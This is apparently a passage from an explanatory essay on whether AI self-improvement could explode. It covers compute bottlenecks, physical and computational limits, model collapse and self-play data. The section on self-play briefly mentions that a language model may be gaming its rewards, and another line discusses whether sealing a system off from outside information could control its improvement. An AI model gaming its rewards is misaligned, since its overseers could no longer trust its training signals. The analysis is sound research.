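Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the most important invention, the transformer, saves proportionally more computation at larger scales. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers improved efficiency about 350-fold. Another 3.7-fold gain came from the discovery that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for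 88% of the total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold.

The total is uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers and the extrapolation covers an enormous range. The pattern is better supported than the total. Most of the other improvements helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

If the pattern holds, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from bigger computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to become about 63% more efficient every year, simply because developers train them with more computation. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing would lose this kind of progress, even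 if its AI researchers kept having good ideas.

Small experiments might also miss the best ideas. An idea that helps enormously at full scale may seem to help only a little in a small test, or even to do harm, and researchers without the chips for a large test might discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest this was because researchers expected ever larger budgets and looked for methods to suit them. Had budgets been fixed, researchers might have found methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already try to do. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have the same incentive to find such methods. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with historical data, because the leading companies' budgets grew throughout the period.

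### Getting more from the same chips

A company short of chips could run smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, the same chips could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu's second specification allows for this, and they point out that such a fixed multiplier changes neither σ nor the condition for an explosion. The multiplier would speed research up only once. To keep the loop accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this gets risky.

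AI researchers could also put more thought into their experiments, discarding weak ideas beforehand or designing one run to answer several questions. If σ is high, this extra thought could replace extra chips. But the gain from discarding bad ideas is limited. If one experiment in ten currently leads to an improvement, perfectly predicting which ones will fail would yield at most ten times as many improvements from the same chips.

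The third possibility is that algorithmic progress itself relieves the shortage. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests on a model of given ability. But the company will also use the better algorithm in its next flagship model, which becomes more capable for the same computation. Whitfill and Wu therefore calculate that efficiency gains leave the number of frontier-sized experiments unchanged. Whether the gains help depends on whether useful tests must grow with the frontier models, and Whitfill and Wu's two specifications make different assumptions about this.

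### Amdahl's law and weak links

Thorstad's argument that the slow part of a process limits the whole has a standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1−f) + f/s]

times faster. Suppose a research project is 60% thinking and coding and 40% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times faster, the project finishes about 2.46 times sooner, and infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 2.5. Amdahl's law is the σ = 0.5 case of the formula above, with the slow part's share as the weight on compute.

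Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They treat production as a chain of essential tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The tasks that improve most slowly, the "weak links", then limit total output. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

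Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3, partly because a survey of many studies found an average of about 0.3 between machines and workers. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises.

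In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces more ideas, which produce more automation, so growth speeds up for decades. If AI continues past patterns, though, the growth rate reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

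Their σ may not carry over to AI research. Whitfill and Wu applied much the same test to AI companies and found the opposite pattern in their first specification, with wages becoming a smaller share of spending as compute got cheaper. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's economy are people, whose productivity improves slowly, whereas the scarce input in a fully automated AI company would be experimental compute. The world's stock of AI chips has lately more than tripled each year.

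### Automating more tasks and buying more chips

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek are more optimistic about explosive growth. In a summary of their work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they calculate that growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in chip research count for about ten times as much as tasks in ordinary production, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

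These thresholds and the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years assume σ = 1, so they leave out the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti emphasise. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. With σ below 1, adding AI workers to the same tasks would make each worker less valuable, and growth would trail off. But they argue that AI can also take over new tasks. Under Amdahl's law, automating 95% of a job makes it at most 20 times faster, while automating 97.5% raises the limit to 40 times. If the share left to people halves every year, the limit doubles every year.

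Davidson and colleagues show that explosive growth would still occur if automation advances fast enough. They describe this as a result about what is possible, and they don't show that it will happen. Automation also works much better as an answer to a shortage of people than to a shortage of chips. An AI can learn to do jobs that people do now, but the experiments still need chips to run on, however many jobs it learns.

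A company can overcome that shortage by buying more chips, and better AI helps to pay for them. Suppose σ is 0.5, the weights are equal and labour is already 100 times its old level. With fixed compute, research effort is twice what it was. If experimental compute triples, research effort rises to nearly 6 times its old level, and if it triples again, to more than 16 times. When compute is the bottleneck, research grows almost as fast as the compute does. (If useful experiments have to be frontier-sized, and the company triples its training runs as well, it can afford no more of them than before.)

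Spending has been growing at about this pace. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is also growing about threefold a year, but they note that the budgets come mostly from investors. The loop in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips therefore depends heavily on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken quickly if those expectations fell. The loop also adds to acceleration only if better AI makes budgets grow faster than they otherwise would.

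Companies could run out of money for more computing power before they run out of ideas. Most AI computing power probably isn't used for frontier AI, so the leading companies could expand theirs for some time by taking a larger share of the total. After that, the total would have to grow faster. Epoch AI says AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year. If it tripled every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy within five years. Cheaper chips would make the money last longer, but companies would still have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

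### How to measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that would answer the question. An AI company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare how much progress each team made. Unlike the historical data, this would separate the effect of extra labour from the effect of extra compute. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the labour. A still cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

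The survey would probably be too imprecise to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the staff raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager can guess that accurately. With 100 times the labour, the same three values of σ give 2, 10 and 30 times the research effort, so even a crude measure of progress would reveal the difference. A company can give a team 100 times as many AI agents for a month, which it can't do with human researchers.

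In a related test described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR let an AI agent spend increasing sums on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas the returns to paying human contributors fell much more slowly. The budget covered both running the agent and running its experiments, so the result can't show which of the two limited progress. To estimate σ, METR would have to repeat the test with a separate budget for each.

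## Limits on how intelligent a system can become

A shortage of chips can slow self-improvement, but a company can eventually buy more. Other limits would remain no matter how many chips it bought. Physics restricts how much any machine can compute, and some problems can't be solved with any amount of computation. Each technology, such as silicon chips or neural networks, also has its own limits, which may be far stricter than the physical ones. These lasting limits are all reasons to expect a ceiling on intelligence, but they imply very different ceilings.

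### How much a machine can compute

The best-known physical bound concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

k_B T ln 2

of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why the cost is unavoidable. The basic laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An experiment confirmed the bound in 2012, according to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.

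Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the chip's power draw as roughly 1.8 kilowatts. That works out to about 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is enough to erase 18 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

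An operation erases more than one bit, though. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that even a very lean circuit must switch about 30 transistors for each four-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, the Rubin chip still uses about 600,000 times the minimum energy. They also estimate that conventional silicon chips could eventually reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

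The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that it performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, and dividing by 20 gives its efficiency:

| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Rubin chip | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Best conventional silicon chip | about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's bound, erasing 30 bits per operation | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

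On these figures the brain is about 3 to 26 times as efficient as the chip, but it is still tens of thousands of times below Landauer's bound. (The comparison is rough, because nobody knows what counts as one operation in a brain.)

Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run on reversible steps, which lose no information and so need not release any heat. In practice, though, every machine makes errors, and removing them requires erasing bits. Markov describes superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 K, that used less energy than the bound, but nobody had managed to scale them up.

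Energy limits how quickly even reversible steps can happen. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram computer that turns its entire mass into usable energy. E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which limits the computer to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar bound in the 1960s, c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but his figure is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's.

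Such a computer would be impractical. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. Lloyd also describes a less extreme version that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Even if each of the Rubin chip's operations counts as a thousand of Lloyd's simpler ones, that is nearly 3 × 10²⁰ times the chip's speed.

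Building bigger machines brings a different problem because signals take longer to cross them. At the 1.83 GHz clock speed of NVIDIA's older H100 chip, light travels only 16 centimetres per tick. A signal would take about 43 milliseconds, or nearly 80 million ticks, to cross a machine as wide as the Earth, and about 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit. The parts of such a machine would have to work mostly on their own and exchange results occasionally. It could consider an enormous number of ideas at once, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last would run no faster than on a small machine.

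### Problems that more computation doesn't solve

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, we could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "loops". The predictor would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist.

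Walsh gave such undecidable problems as one reason to doubt a runaway intelligence explosion, since no improvement in performance will make them decidable. Yampolskiy replied that a system can be superintelligent without solving them, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He is right, and the theorem also applies to people. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but a better reasoner could still settle many individual cases that people haven't.

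Other problems are solvable in principle but take too much computing power. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play in a generalized version of chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. If a problem takes twice as long with each item we add, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, nearly 3 × 10²⁰ times faster than today's chip, could handle about 68 more.

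In an earlier paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) concluded that some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. He assumed that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The result on chess doesn't need that assumption. His conclusion about hardware doesn't follow even if P differs from NP, because a cleverer method can find a better approximation on the same machine. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any computer to list, and no program plays it perfectly. Programs still play far better than the best people, in large part because their methods have improved.

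Some games do have a ceiling that players can reach. Most adults already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so more intelligence wouldn't help them do better. Researchers solved checkers in 2007 and found that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat a perfect opponent. Ord adds that an optimal reasoner can still lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player who starts without a queen will probably lose to a grandmaster.

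Hutter suspects that the universe contains enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. The room for superintelligence depends on the gap between the best human play and perfect play. Tic-tac-toe has no such gap, but chess has a large one, and most of science and engineering is far more complex than chess.

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, impose another kind of limit. Tiny differences between two states of the atmosphere grow exponentially, so a small error in today's measurements eventually ruins the forecast. Suppose that errors double every two days, that we measure temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, and that a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so we can forecast ten days ahead. Measurements a thousand times as precise add only about ten more doublings, which makes thirty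 days, and measurements a trillion times as precise bring us to about ninety. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement buys the same twenty days. (These are invented round numbers. The real atmosphere is probably less forgiving, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones.)

Chaos limits prediction much more severely than it limits engineering. A system far more intelligent than any person would still be unable to forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but it might not need to, since it could design buildings that survive any likely storm.

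### Ord's list of ceilings

Ord notes that discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He lists several places where it could stop:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an optimal reasoner has to run experiments to learn about the world, and can't predict everything.
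- **Available resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics permits.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best program for the same computer.
- **Training data.** Some information may be missing from the data the system can get.
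- **The starting system.** A weakness in the first AI could stop the climb before any of these limits matters.

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit on hardware efficiency by calculating the least energy a silicon chip needs to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, and the Rubin chip has already achieved part of that gain.

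Silicon chips could still become about 240 times as efficient as Rubin with four-bit operations, and about 130 times as efficient with 16-bit operations. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate in roughly 20 years, or sooner if AI sped up the work. They would then still be about 2,500 times less efficient than Landauer's bound allows.

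No comparable estimate exists for neural networks, although any fixed set of chips must have some ceiling. A computer with N bits of memory can hold at most 2^N different programs, so on any agreed test one of them is the best. But a system that improves itself in small steps may never find that program. It could reach a design that no small change improves, even though a completely different design would be much better.

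Yampolskiy's 2015 paper gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it can find nothing more to improve. It stops at roughly 1.24 times its original speed for reasons unrelated to physics, and a better optimiser might have stopped much later. Ord likewise points out that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels, and that a system could stall because it has become too large or complicated to keep improving.

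The limits of a particular technology don't always last. A standard rule of optics implied that chipmakers' 193-nanometre lasers couldn't print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Engineers learned to distort the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right, and Markov reports that chipmakers later used the same lasers to make the 14-nanometre generation of chips. Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The industry once expected 10 GHz processors from a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

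A system that reached the limits of silicon might be able to design replacement hardware, and progress would then pause only until somebody built it. A weakness in the system's ability to invent would be harder to overcome, because the system would need that ability to fix it. The idea for a fix might have to come from people or a different AI.

### Whether faster or more numerous means more intelligent

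Chips could improve enormously without making any individual system cleverer. Hutter imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants and surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. If only the inhabitants speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions. But new observations would also seem to them to arrive more slowly, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

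Walsh argues similarly that a dog wouldn't learn to play chess merely by thinking faster. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of chess lessons. His better example is an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran fast enough. More speed does let a system do something new when the task has a deadline, but it doesn't help with a problem the system could never solve, however long it had.

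Running more copies of a system may not make the group more intelligent. Hutter notes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but that involving more people in a decision doesn't reliably improve it. Much depends on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. Suppose a system solves a certain problem once in every thousand attempts. If a computer can check the answers, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and five thousand have a 99% chance, so the group looks far more intelligent than any of its members. If nobody can check, a correct answer can't be picked out from the thousands of wrong ones. Copies also don't help if the system has no chance of solving the problem.

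Hutter doubts that intelligence could explode on fixed computing power, even with better algorithms. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the roughly 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2, although part of such gains may depend on growing computing power. His argument that speed and intelligence are different is stronger, because two programs that always give the same answers differ only in how long they take.

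### How close people are to the top

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but better and better systems could approach it.

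Intelligence on this scale can't explode, since it can't pass AIXI's score. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) would make scores approaching 1 grow toward infinity, much as a steadily falling failure rate makes a time horizon infinite. But Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess. He adds that tiny differences near the top could still matter greatly in a winner-take-all competition, as in a sprint.

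If people were already close to the top of the intelligence scale, Hutter argues, more advanced minds would differ from us mainly in speed and in how much information they had. We could record what they did, replay it in slow motion and understand it. People aren't close to the top in chess, since a grandmaster who had a whole day for each move would almost certainly still lose to a good program. Hutter can't rule out that people are near-optimal at achieving their goals in general, but he doubts it and knows of no good argument for it.

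The known physical limits make growth finite, but they are far above the human level. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on 20 watts. NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt site has five million times as much power and 40,000 Rubin chips, which together perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is 140,000 to 1.4 million times the estimates for one brain. This doesn't make the site that many times more intelligent than a person, but it does mean that a lack of raw computation won't keep machines at the human level.

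A more serious objection is that useful intelligence might reach its limit early. The best people may already make nearly all the good decisions that the available information permits, with the rest down to luck. Forecasting world events is a natural test of this, because the future is partly chaotic and a computer can score the results. Suppose a team of the best human forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions and scored almost the same.

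We would see a near tie if both teams had reached a ceiling. We might also see one if AI systems were in the middle of overtaking people, since any system that starts behind and ends ahead has to draw level on the way. A single contest can't distinguish these cases, and both teams may have been limited by the same public information.

Luck also hides differences in forecasting skill. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average squared error of 0.21, while a weaker one says 60% and has an average of 0.22. It takes many such questions to tell them apart. Even if forecasting did have a ceiling near the level of the best people, that wouldn't imply a similar ceiling for designing chips or proving theorems, where a better idea can succeed regardless of unpredictable world events.

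A stronger test would give several generations of AI systems the same large set of forecasting questions and the same information. If newer systems stopped forecasting better than older ones while still improving at other work, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on forecasting. If they kept forecasting better, a tie with the best people would have been only a stage in overtaking them.

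## Data: what a system can learn without new information from outside

Ord lists training data among the ceilings because no system can learn a fact that is missing from everything it can observe. A self-improving AI will produce enormous amounts of text and code, but it is unclear how much it can learn from them. It can learn a great deal about games and mathematics this way, but it can learn only as much about the outside world as follows from the information it already has.

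### Mahoney's bound

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney studied programs that write their own replacements. In his definition, a program improves itself recursively if it outputs a program that does better at a fixed goal, which outputs a better one still, and so on forever. Mahoney announced a working example in a 2008 mailing-list message, *A model of RSI*, and called it "rather trivial".

Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's proof that the algorithmic information in the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. To recreate version 1,000,000, we need only the first version and an instruction to continue until version 1,000,000. Writing that number takes 20 bits, so a million rounds of improvement add about 20 bits plus a small overhead,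 and a billion rounds add about 30.

Yampolskiy infers that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice. He also gives an informal version of the argument, in which any agent that can build a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it builds. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* rejects this reasoning and compares it to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

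The essay's main objection is that algorithmic information doesn't measure ability. Random noise has more of it than anything else of the same length, so a program could add a million bits by storing a million coin flips and be no better at anything. Conversely, a 400-bit program with unlimited memory might simulate a universe that includes civilisations far better at mathematics than ours, even though those civilisations would contain only 400 bits of algorithmic information.

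### What a game's rules already contain

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. They imply, for example, that a king and rook can checkmate a lone king, but a beginner who has only read the rules usually can't do it. The beginner has all the necessary information but still has to work out what follows from it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero worked out how to play well by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. Training adjusted its network to predict the winner more accurately and to prefer the moves that looked strongest when it searched ahead. A stronger network then made the search better and the opponent harder to beat. AlphaZero became far better than any person, yet by Mahoney's measure it learned almost nothing, because its short training program is enough to recreate the finished player.

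Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve this puzzle by measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 updates. In each update, a simple rule set every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours.

Each of these rules takes only eight bits to write down, but they produced very different results. One produced a pattern so regular that the model almost immediately had little left to learn. Another produced a pattern that looked random, and the model learned nothing from it. With a third, the model improved slowly and kept finding more structure. Self-made data is therefore useful only if the learner cannot predict it at first but it is regular enough to learn.

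A system can also learn more from data it already has. Finzi and colleagues found that a model learned more structure from chess records when the final position came before the moves, because it had to work out how the game could have reached that position.

These gains are limited to what a system can work out from the information it already has. The rules of chess don't determine who won yesterday's tournament, so no amount of self-play would reveal it. Yampolskiy asks whether self-improvement could happen in a sealed system, and suggests that limiting access to outside information might control how fast the system improves. AlphaZero is a reason not to rely on this, since a sealed system could still become much better at mathematics and programming, which are among the skills it would need to improve itself.

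### How a rare case disappears

AlphaZero had rules that decided who won each game. If a model trains on its own output with nothing to correct it, gaps and errors build up from one generation to the next, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Suppose a model learns from 100 photos of birds, one of which shows a kingfisher, and reproduces the frequencies perfectly. It generates 100 new photos to train its successor, and each has a 1% chance of showing a kingfisher. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor's training photos contain no kingfishers and it gives them a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later generation can produce one.

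If the kingfisher survives, it faces a similar risk in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten. The same process eventually removes the common ones too, until every photo shows the same species.

Larger samples slow this down. If we measure diversity by the chance that two random photos show different species, each generation loses on average 1/N of it, where N is the number of photos. Diversity halves in 69 generations with 100 photos, and in about 690,000 generations with a million. But a species that appears only once in those million photos still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

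Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every short passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. They also wrote passages that the first model would never have written, so they were adding errors as well as losing rare cases. For example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model trained on synthetic text wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

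When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. They also generated text with a method that favoured likely continuations, which probably lost rare cases faster than random sampling would have.

### Keeping the original data

Developers don't usually throw their old data away, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out. Meta's first three generations of Llama models trained on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, later models got steadily worse. When the new stories joined a growing collection that included the originals, later models did as well as the first or better. (The "original"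 stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

Models that generated images of faces still got worse when the data accumulated, though much more slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses.

For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit. Each generation introduces a random error of about the same size. But the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the collection, so its error is divided by n and its squared error by n². The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. If the first model's squared error is 1, the simplest version of the calculation gives:

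| Data for the nth generation | Error after 100 generations | Error after a million |
|---|---|---|
| One batch from the latest model | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| n batches, all from the latest model | 5.2 | 14.4 |
| Everything so far, including the original data | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Even in the bottom row, the error ends up about 64% larger than if training had stopped after the first generation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. Keeping the original data prevents collapse, but self-improvement also needs something that makes each generation better than the last.

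### Zenil's argument and its central assumption

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives the most general argument that a closed loop must degenerate. Each generation trains on a mixture of data, where a share α is fresh data from the world and the rest is the previous model's output. If α stays constant and the model fits the mixture perfectly, each round removes a fraction α of the remaining error. With 1% fresh data, half the error is gone after 69 rounds.

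Without fresh data, a model trained on its own output loses variety because each sample is finite. Its averages also drift at random, with nothing to pull them back towards the truth. Zenil argued that as an AI becomes independent of people, the share of outside data in its training, α, must fall towards zero. The model would then degenerate whatever its architecture, and combining several models would only delay this.

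A falling share of outside data doesn't have to cause a collapse. Suppose fresh data makes up 1/2 of the training mixture in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The share falls to zero, but the remaining error, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, also falls to zero, as long as the samples grow fast enough to keep random errors small. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the original data also made up a shrinking share of the collection, and the language models didn't collapse.

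A system that learns without people can still depend on outside information. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of programming problems. If it trains on all its answers, it mostly learns to repeat its mistakes. If an automatic test first removes the wrong answers, the model trains only on the correct ones and should solve more next time. The model wrote every example, but the test added outside information because its results don't depend on the model's own judgment of its answers.

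Zenil originally replied that such loops need a perfect checker, which doesn't exist for most of language, reasoning or the physical world. He added that a checker that is itself a trained model can also degenerate. In the more cautious revised paper, Zenil accepts that games, proof checkers, software benchmarks and experiments keep a system open to correction. A highly autonomous system could keep looking for outside evidence, and might design better experiments as it became more capable.

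The remaining claim, that generating text and retraining on it doesn't amount to self-improvement, is well supported, but it isn't a strong argument against systems that learn from checked proofs, software tests and users' reactions.

### Why language models don't yet improve like AlphaZero

Researchers have tried to reproduce AlphaZero's success by having a language model invent problems and then solve them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) used Finzi and colleagues' measure to track how much learnable structure such problems contained over nine rounds. The amount rose and fell without a steady upward trend. Rewards can also shift back and forth between the model's roles as problem-setter and solver. If they do so while the problems contain no more structure than before, this suggests that the model is gaming its rewards rather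 than learning.

These experiments used fairly small models, but reviews of the field report a similar pattern. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that learn from their own signals reliably improve at first, then level off below models trained on correct answers from outside. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that current self-improvement consistently levels off. The latter paper treats model collapse as a separate hazard, because a system that understood itself perfectly could still run out of variety in its data.

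AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, and the game provided an endless variety of positions. A language model has to invent its own problems, which may be too easy, impossible or much like the previous ones. Better methods could remove this weakness in how today's systems choose problems, so it doesn't show that models can learn only a little from self-made data in mathematics or programming.

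### What people still supply

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will hold AI back. Cunningham and colleagues cite several who think it could, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data. The answer probably depends on the kind of data, because some kinds are much easier to replace than others.

An AI can most easily replace examples of expert work, such as proofs, programs and legal briefs, when a computer can check the result. It can then make its own attempts and keep the good ones as fast as its chips allow. Without such a check, it needs experts or real outcomes to tell which attempts are good. It could write a thousand legal briefs in an hour, but it would have to wait months or years for courts to rule on them.

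Data on people's preferences is harder to replace, because preferences are facts about people. A model can predict many of them from past choices, and a simulated user may be good enough for routine decisions. But simulated users have only the preferences the model already predicts, so they can't show where those predictions are wrong, especially for products nobody has seen before. Real users provide this feedback whenever they accept, edit or reject an answer. A popular product can collect millions of these reactions a day, although users may not know for years whether the advice they liked was good.

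Much practical knowledge has never been written down. An experienced mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound without being able to explain how. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, or about $125,000 per person alive today. Most of that would go towards collecting a gigabit of knowledge from each person at the speed people can speak or type. Dictating a gigabit of plain text at normal speaking speed would take more than a year of full-time work. The true cost should be lower, because people in the same job know many of the same things.

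Cameras and other sensors could collect some of this know-how while people work, without anyone having to explain it. Robots could also acquire it through practice. A thousand robots get a thousand hours of practice in an hour, but each attempt still takes as long as the physical task. Simulated practice can be far faster, but the skill will work on real machines only if the simulation is accurate enough.

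Records of the physical world already come largely from instruments, and an AI could direct more of these instruments. Simulation can replace many measurements when the physical laws are known and the computation is feasible, but it can't supply facts such as where a particular ore deposit lies. The AI could fill gaps more efficiently with its own experiments than with a random collection of records, because it could choose the experiments that best distinguish between its theories. Records of the social world are harder to produce on demand, because prices, elections and recessions depend on what people do, and most of these events happen only once.

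### Data that takes time

Some information arrives slowly because the process that produces it is slow. To observe what a drug does to people after twenty years, we have to wait twenty years. A trial that follows a million patients for one year can let us observe very rare side effects, but not those that take longer than a year to appear.

This delay has had serious consequences. From about 1940, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. Giving the drug to more women in 1940 would not have revealed the cancer sooner, because it took years to appear.

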